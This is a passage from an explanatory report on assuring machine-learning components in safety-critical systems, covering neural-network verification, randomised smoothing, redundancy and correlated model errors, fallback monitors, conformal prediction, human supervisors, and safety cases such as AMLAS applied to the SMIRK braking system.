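|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of two brightness levels is barely visible, yet the network has no guarantee against it on more than a fifth of the images it classifies correctly. Training networks to be provable also lowers their ordinary accuracy; networks trained without this aim routinely exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. A developer who needs another nine of reliability on ordinary images would therefore lose reliability by training this way.

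Even a certified accuracy of 100% would cover only small neighbourhoods around the test images. A pedestrian who turns sideways changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, which takes the image outside its neighbourhood. Images a car encounters in use are also unlabelled, so a proof of robustness shows that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct, and the proof can hold even when the network overlooks a pedestrian.

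Some of the competition's problems are meant to represent more realistic changes. One set covers the movement of an indoor robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 claims. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Another set concerns classifiers that screen sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them to lists of numbers and drew a box around them. α,β-CROWN proved 418 claims and disproved 662. A proof covers everything in the box, but a patient may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

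### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives local guarantees for networks that are too large for exact verification. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the vote only slightly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer's share of the vote is at least *p*, the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

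R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.25 and *p* is 99%, *R* is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit, that is about five brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

The developer can only estimate *p* by sampling. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the failure-free bound from the previous section shows, with 99.9% confidence, that other answers have a share below 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. *R* is then 0.95, the most that this number of copies can support. A ceiling of this kind explains the zeros in results for handwritten digits from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025):

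| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic smoothing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.6% | 69.0% | 0% |
| With training for consistent answers under noise | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0% |

The figures at radius 0 roughly correspond to ordinary accuracy. Handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify, and photographs are harder because noise hides details that the network needs. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes removing the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, before using an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this approach to a classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of noise-free ImageNet photographs, but finds that extra denoising steps add randomness and lower the classifier's accuracy.

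A smoothing certificate applies to the vote, not the original network, so the car has to run the vote for every image. At ten images a second, 100,000 copies of each would require a million network runs a second. Using 1,000 copies would reduce that to 10,000 runs a second but limit *R* to about 0.62. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This is easier to fix, because lowering that chance to 10⁻⁹ reduces the largest possible *R* for 100,000 copies only from 0.95 to 0.88.

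### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound covers all images from the same source as the training data, not just those close to a labelled image. But it limits only the error rate and doesn't rule out any particular error.

Suppose a network gets all *n* of its training examples right. The failure-free bound doesn't apply, because training chose the weights to fit those examples. A network with an error rate of at least ε would fit them all by luck with probability at most e^(−nε). If training could have produced any of *N* networks, the chance that at least one bad network fits all the examples is at most *N* times as large. Keeping that chance below α requires

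n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/α)) / ε.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln *N* is about 288,000, so showing an error rate below 10⁻³ takes 288 million examples. If the developer instead tests the finished network on examples not used in training, *N* is 1 and about 3,000 examples are enough. For a network with 3.6 million parameters and 100,000 training images, the formula gives an upper bound of 800 on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

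Tighter bounds account for how simple the trained network is. If someone could compress the ACAS Xu network to a tenth of its size, the requirement would fall to 29 million examples, which is still almost 10,000 times as many as the separate test needs. Both methods assume that the data the network receives in use comes from the same source as the examples, so neither covers distribution shift.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges for machine learning in aviation. It plans to use results from MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine-learning applications, to specify how manufacturers can meet its objectives. A developer with plenty of labelled data is usually better off setting some aside for testing.

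### Where proofs are useful

Proofs are most useful for networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can define "directly ahead" with a distance and an angle, but can't define a pedestrian in pixels. Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, gave the competition networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay within a given range under stated conditions. α,β-CROWN settled all 62 problems in the set, proving 45 claims and disproving 17. A counterexample is also useful, because it gives the developer a specific input to investigate.

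Good advice at one moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight. Engineers therefore also try to prove that a controller keeps a vehicle safe over time, which requires a model of how the vehicle moves. In the drone problems in the table above, that model is a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion. The 68 proofs apply to the model, so engineers still need tests to show how closely a real drone matches it.

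The same idea can partly make up for the lack of a formula for images. One set of problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The designers put a second network in front of it, which generates a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway at sunset.

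Engineers can also leave the perception network unverified and prove properties of a simpler component that limits what the network can do. For example, they could require a car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its lidar shows to be clear, and verify the component that enforces this rule. The proof would hold even if the camera network missed a pedestrian, provided the lidar detected something in the way.

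## Building a dependable system around a fallible model

A safeguard outside the model, such as a speed limit based on lidar, lets engineers accept a less reliable model. They still have to work out how much less reliable the model can be, and the safeguard adds hardware, staff or downtime.

### From a system target to a requirement on the model

Analysts start with the maximum permitted rate of a hazard and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could lead to it. They then divide the permitted rate among the components. In aviation, they normally do this for hardware but not for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends the division to a learned component and then to the individual images it processes.

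Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. Pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier analysis of the system allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Halving that to allow for two signs on an average flight leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

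The system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking distance use up 66 of those metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds. In that time the system examines 12 images, and it warns the pilot if it finds the sign in at least six. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses the sign in each image with probability *m*, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

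P = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. *P* reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *m* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a *P* of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A function that may fail only once in 5,000 uses can thus rely on a detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten. By Pai's formula, measuring the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 26,400 independent test images.

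The weak point is the assumption that consecutive images are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, but keeps the assumption for setting the requirement and says that developers must test the finished component on realistic sequences. That test matters because the detector can miss the same sign repeatedly for the same reason. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the detector misses it in all 12 images, the miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, but the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit.

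Pai's design has no separate monitor. If engineers add one that catches a share *c* of the component's failures, and a fallback that then works with probability *f*, a system limit of *T* allows the component to fail at a rate of

T / (1 − cf).

With *c* at 99% and *f* at 99.9%, the component may fail 91 times as often as it could alone. The model itself may gain much less. A monitor that caught 90% of missed signs would raise the component's allowed failure rate tenfold, to 2 × 10⁻³, but the allowed miss rate per image only from 12.4% to about 18%. Engineers also need evidence for *c*. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches 99% of failures, they need about 300 failures and the monitor must catch them all. A good model may take years to fail that many times.

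### Redundant channels

Aircraft makers guard against broken hardware by installing several channels that do the same job. With three channels and a majority vote, the system fails only if at least two channels do. If each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

P = 3p² − 2p³.

Three channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands then give a system failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three, these common-cause failures contribute 10⁻⁴ and the independent ones only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The system is then about ten times as reliable as one channel, instead of 330 times, and a fourth or fifth channel with the same weakness would barely help.

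Running three copies of one trained model protects against a broken computer, but if all three receive the same image, they make the same mistakes.

Testing may not reveal that redundant program versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably record no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

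Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having different people write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this approach in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

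Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain, and on two inputs eight of them failed. Programs from both universities shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they examined to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification.

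In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidates, 48 of which passed the 200 tests.

| | Student programmers | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
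| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

Voting still helped. A single AI-written version failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a group of three failed on an average of 131. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one input in the million. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a particular group will be one of them. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version had to follow.

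Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, add that voting brought considerable benefits on average even in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The benefit for a particular system is hard to quantify.

### Models that make the same mistakes

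Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even though companies use different data and designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing each channel with a better model may make the channels less independent.

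A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that its best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

These rates come from exam questions and may not carry over to cameras. But two pedestrian detectors trained on the same labelled images can both learn the annotators' mistakes. A camera and a lidar are more likely to fail independently because darkness blinds only the camera, although heavy fog can impair both.

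Three channels need roughly three times the computers, power and cooling of one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also puts the cost of developing *N* independent versions at about *N* times that of one. AI has made writing the extra versions much cheaper, but somebody still has to maintain and test them.

Two channels are enough if the system has a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose wing slats and flaps had two different control programs. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways similarly turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Stopping at each disagreement makes the system less available. If each channel fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the two disagree about twice in 1,000, so the system stops about twice as often as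 a single channel would fail.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can pair a complex controller with a much simpler one instead of duplicating it. In the simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor switches control to the simple, trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

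For a car, the simple controller might just brake in a straight line. Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v*, can accelerate at up to *A* and can brake at *b*, and the monitor checks it every *T* seconds. The monitor has to assume that the learned controller will accelerate as hard as possible until the next check. The car can still stop if the clear distance ahead is at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2b).

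At 15 metres per second, with *A* at 3 and *b* at 6 metres per second squared and ten checks a second, the monitor must take over if the clear distance is less than 21 metres. The rule works for stationary obstacles however badly the learned controller behaves, provided the lidar measurement and the assumed braking are right. If a wet road halves the braking, the distance rises to 41 metres. If engineers always assume a wet road, the car drives more slowly than it needs to in dry weather.

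Burns and Littlewood explain why a simple second channel can be worth more than a complex one. They build on earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby on systems in which either of two channels can prevent a failure. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with some probability. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. If pfd is A's probability of failure on demand and pnp is the probability that B is not perfect, then

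P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd × pnp.

If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors are 99% confident that channel B is perfect, the bound on the system's probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁵. The failure rate of A can be multiplied by the 1% chance that B is imperfect because B's perfection doesn't depend on which demand arrives. However, assessors can misjudge both channels for the same reason, so their two estimates may be linked. The system must also act whenever B signals it to, so in a simplex design the monitor has to be as trustworthy as the simple controller.

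The pattern suits networks too large for the proofs engineers can apply to small ones. Its main limitation is that it requires a safe, simple action. A car can usually stop, though not safely everywhere, while an aircraft has to keep flying. The Boeing 777 therefore has a simpler set of flight-control laws in reserve, based on those of the older 747.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that can't check a model's output directly can check whether the input resembles the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Researchers often set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, a basic method based on the classifier's confidence accepted about two-thirds of images from categories similar to the training ones and about half of those from clearly different categories. Some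 better methods accepted about a fifth of the clearly different images but around 60% of the similar ones.

Such a monitor would deserve little credit in a safety calculation, and it also reduces the system's availability. If it rejects 5% of familiar images at ten images a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but the car travels further in the meantime.

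SafeML compares the distribution of values in incoming images with that in the training images. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated line of vehicles that read speed-limit signs. SafeML measures how far apart the two distributions are and estimates the probability that chance would produce so large a difference. If that probability is below 1%, the vehicles stop relying on the sign reader and switch to a more basic form of cruise control. The framework also accounts for speed, the distance between vehicles and sensor quality.

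However, SafeML detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. It would flag a muddy sign that the model may read correctly, but not a clean sign that the model may misread.

CUBICS addresses the question of where a model is weak. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations and keep a separate count of successes and failures in each, for instance while the model runs in a car without controlling it. They tried this with an object detector on a public set of driving images:

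| Situation | People in the images | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is enough reason to collect more data or keep the car out of fog at dawn. CUBICS gives engineers the figures they need to decide when a fallback should take over, but does not trigger the fallback itself. The counts are right only if the system recognises each situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-weather results as fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved.

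### Refusing difficult cases

A model can also abstain on the inputs it is least confident about, leaving them to somebody else. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is its error rate on those answers. Plotting risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 wrong, and a radiologist reads those it refuses. The radiologist errs on 2% of them.

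| Coverage | Model's errors | Risk | Scans for the radiologist | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 2% | 0 | 200 |
| 90% | 63 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 70% | 14 | 0.2% | 3,000 | 74 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 105 |

If the model refuses 30% of the scans, its reliability on the rest improves by one nine, but a radiologist needs 250 hours to read the refused scans at five minutes each. The first 1,000 refusals are worthwhile, because the model would have got one in seven of those scans wrong. Among the next 2,000, it would have got only one in 41 wrong. Refusing half the scans lowers the model's error rate on the rest further but raises the total number of errors, because the radiologist then reads many scans that the model would have got right and misreads some of them.

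Abstention can't remove errors the model makes confidently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models gave the same wrong answer to a science question, both usually had high confidence scores. The sample was small, with only a dozen shared errors in one comparison.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. For a model that diagnoses scans, the developer takes labelled scans that the model did not train on and records the score it gives each correct diagnosis. With 999 scans and a target of 99%, the threshold is the 990th score, counting from the best. For a new scan, the system lists every diagnosis that scores at least as well as the threshold. If the new scan comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the list contains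 the correct diagnosis with at least 99% probability. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces longer lists.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If the lists are right for only 80% of a group that makes up 2% of patients, but for 99.4% of everyone else, the average is still 99%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate on the cases where the system acts alone. If it acts alone only when the list has a single diagnosis, and this happens for 7,000 scans out of 10,000, all 100 permitted errors could fall among those 7,000, an error rate of 1.4%. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different. Extreme targets also require too many examples, about 1/α for a guarantee of 1 − α. With fewer than a million examples, a list guaranteed to be wrong at most once in a million times would have to include every diagnosis.

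### A person as the fallback

Many of these devices eventually hand the problem to a person, who may be less dependable than assumed in the calculation. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

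Improving a model makes its errors rarer and therefore harder for a supervisor to catch. If supervisors behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, cutting a model's error rate fiftyfold, from 50% to 1%, would reduce the errors they missed only about twelvefold. If a model were wrong on 2% of scans and a radiologist missed 30% of its errors, 6,000 wrong results per million scans would get through, compared with 200 if the radiologist caught 99% of the errors. People who rarely do a job themselves also lose practice at it, but they still have to take over in the hardest cases.

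In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 100 metres away and had ample room to stop. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

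Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and doing too little about operator complacency. The company could check recordings of its operators but rarely did, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. That saved a lot of money, since keeping one seat filled around the clock takes more than four full-time workers. Driverless-taxi companies now spread the cost by having remote staff assist many cars, but those staff can't brake for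 a pedestrian who is a second away.

The car had another fallback that did not depend on anyone's attention, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber later left Volvo's system on during tests and put a second person back in the car.

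## Safety cases and cross-industry functional safety standards

Uber's test car depended on a detector, a braking system and an operator working together, so testing any one of them could not have shown that the car was safe. A safety case combines different kinds of evidence, such as test results for a detector, a proof about a braking controller and records of how attentive the operators are. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, centers on a safety case.

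### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that the developer wants the assessor to accept, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". The evidence might be test results on 100,000 images. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that the images cover all the weather the car will drive in. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof, such as that the camera lens is clean. If the lens gets dirty, the test results no longer support the claim, even though they are still accurate.

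Developers break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. The claim that a car is safe around pedestrians might depend on three others: the detector finds pedestrians, the brakes respond in time, and the car rarely brakes for no reason.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, has six stages. In each, the developer produces documents and test results and uses them to fill in a template for one part of the safety argument. The developer may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

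In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not invent it. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian, the second accepts the image, and the detection passes a few simple rules.

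| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to show | Borg and colleagues' evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | How the learned component could contribute to a hazard | Two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets that would control those hazards | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres; at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres |
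| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures, and different figures for training and testing |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model and settings is sound, and the model passes the developers' own tests | A log of the choices, and results on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data the developers never used | A separate team's results on 208,884 images: 3.2% missed, 0.015% false detections |
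| 6. Deployment | The model works in the whole system, which can cope with its errors | The car braked in all 25 encounters with pedestrians and avoided 23 collisions |

Making SMIRK less likely to miss a pedestrian also makes it more likely to brake unnecessarily. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but cannot prevent it from stopping suddenly for no reason. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car. Borg and colleagues counted this test as a pass because the requirement was only to start braking.

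The choice of targets may be the weakest part of a safety case. Borg and colleagues took one target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was adequate. Pai, by contrast, derived the permitted miss rate for his runway signs from a limit on failures per flight hour. AMLAS leaves this derivation to the engineers responsible for the whole system and assumes they have done it correctly.

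SMIRK's operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its safety case still required 34 documents, datasets and other items, and Borg and colleagues concluded that its size was considerable. A safety case for driving on a city street would need far more. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to keep checking their assumptions after release. For example, if a detector is approved only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

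AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. The stages are harder to separate for these systems because the reward developers choose in the learning stage affects which situations the system explores, and therefore which data it learns from.

### How doubt accumulates

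Suppose a system is acceptably safe only if the claims from all six stages are true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each claim. If the claims are independent, the assessor's confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Independence means that learning whether one claim is true would not change the assessor's confidence in the others.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also gives a more cautious method of adding up the doubts about each claim. If six claims each carry 5% doubt, the total is 30%, so confidence in the whole is at least 70%, whether or not the claims are independent.

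| Number of claims, each held at 95% | Confidence if they are independent | Lowest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 74% | 70% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

Dependence can also raise the result. If the assessor's only doubt is whether the simulator is realistic, and all six claims depend on that, then the claims are either all true or all false, and confidence in the whole is 95%.

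Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of a safety case, with seven components, about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. They calculated that 95% confidence in that part would require 99.3% confidence in each component, by either method. They expected this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case.

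Separate arguments for the same claim reduce the doubt about it. If a road test and a mathematical proof each leave a 5% doubt, and the doubts are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both are wrong. As with redundant channels, a shared weakness, such as relying on the same wrong braking distance, would make the second argument worth much less.

Having 95% confidence in a claim of a very low failure rate also has limited use. An assessor might be 95% sure that a system fails at most once in a million demands, but not know how often it fails if that claim is false. In the worst case, it would fail every time, so the assessor can only conclude that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 5%. To reach a stronger conclusion, the assessor needs either much higher confidence or evidence about how often the system could fail if the claim is false.

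### Arguments that persuade without being right

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised a related concern of hers, that regulators who read the argument may adopt the mindset of its writers instead of acting as their adversaries.

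The usual example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review blamed a "culture of paper safety" that came at the expense of real safety. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and concentrating on risks.

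Bloomfield and Rushby's framework is meant to counter confirmation bias by making people record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) says that analysts using the framework also build counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite of a claim.

Borg and colleagues published all of SMIRK's safety case, so others can look for defeaters in it, and there are at least two. One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five images, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in at most one image, but the verification results use a threshold of 97%. SMIRK achieved 97.7%, so it passed the test but failed the requirement as written.

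The other defeater concerns the anomaly detector. Without it, the model had a false detection rate of 0.21% per image, about twice the limit. Adding it cut the rate to 0.015% but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. That average is below the limit of 7%, but about 90% of the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. If he appears in a third of the images taken within 50 metres, as the design of the dataset suggests, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them, based on the published counts. The training data contained no construction workers, so the detector may have treated his clothes as anomalous.

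Borg and colleagues checked separately that SMIRK met its targets for children, the group with the most errors overall, but did not report the same check for the worker. These misses also matter more than isolated errors would, because once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it. SMIRK braked in all eight simulated encounters with the worker, but a system that ignored him in 8% of encounters would still pass eight such tests about half the time.

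Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied to the critics in general. They reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Habli and Hawkins are not neutral, since they helped write AMLAS.

Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why confirmation bias does not undermine civil aviation, where the FAA authorises some of the manufacturers' engineers to approve work on its behalf. His question is less persuasive now than it was in 2014. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, a US House of Representatives committee found that some Boeing employees with this authority had failed to represent the FAA's interests.

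Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company explicitly to find flaws. This is probably the strongest remedy, though the outsiders need access to the evidence and enough time to examine it. Measuring progress is harder. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. The count doesn't reflect how serious the remaining defeaters are. If nine of ten are resolved, the tenth may be that the detector fails to detect construction workers. The count also omits defeaters nobody has thought of.

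### What IEC 61508 requires of software

Safety standards list the work that experts consider adequate for a given level of risk, so developers do not have to argue everything from the beginning. In IEC 61508, software inherits the safety integrity level (SIL) and failure limit of the function it serves. But Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that developers have to follow recommended development methods rather than demonstrate that the software meets the limit.

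Part 3 of the standard lists these methods in tables, which rate each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended or without a recommendation either way. The highly recommended techniques include coding standards, small modules and, at SIL 4, the same demanding test coverage that avionics engineers use at level A. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify this to the assessor.

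The tables fit a trained model badly because they concern code rather than weights. The program that runs a neural network can be short, tidy and thoroughly tested. If somebody replaced the weights with random numbers, the detector would be useless, but the program would still satisfy the tables. The tables also don't cover whether the training images include construction workers or whether the labels are right. One table lists artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults, but the 2010 edition recommends against using it at SIL 2 and above.

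IEC 61508 also offers a statistical route for existing software with a long record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that this route usually fails, even for an operating system with about 100 million hours of failure-free running, which is nominally more than enough for SIL 3. The new use must have exactly the same distribution of inputs as the old one, and every past failure must have been detected. A company might want to use this route for a pretrained model that has already processed billions of images, but few developers of such models could show that either condition holds.

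Software can also fail because of hidden dependencies. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published *Functional safety and AI systems*, known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It classifies an AI component by where developers use it and by how well they can assure the technology. There are six levels of use:

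| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make decisions | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make decisions | A model that reports worn sensors |
| B1 | Used to develop the safety system, and able to make decisions | A tool that writes code nobody reviews |
| B2 | Used to develop the safety system, but unable to make decisions | A tool that suggests tests to an engineer |
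| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it | A learned controller whose mistakes trigger more emergency stops |
| D | Outside the safety system and isolated from it | A sales forecast on a separate computer |

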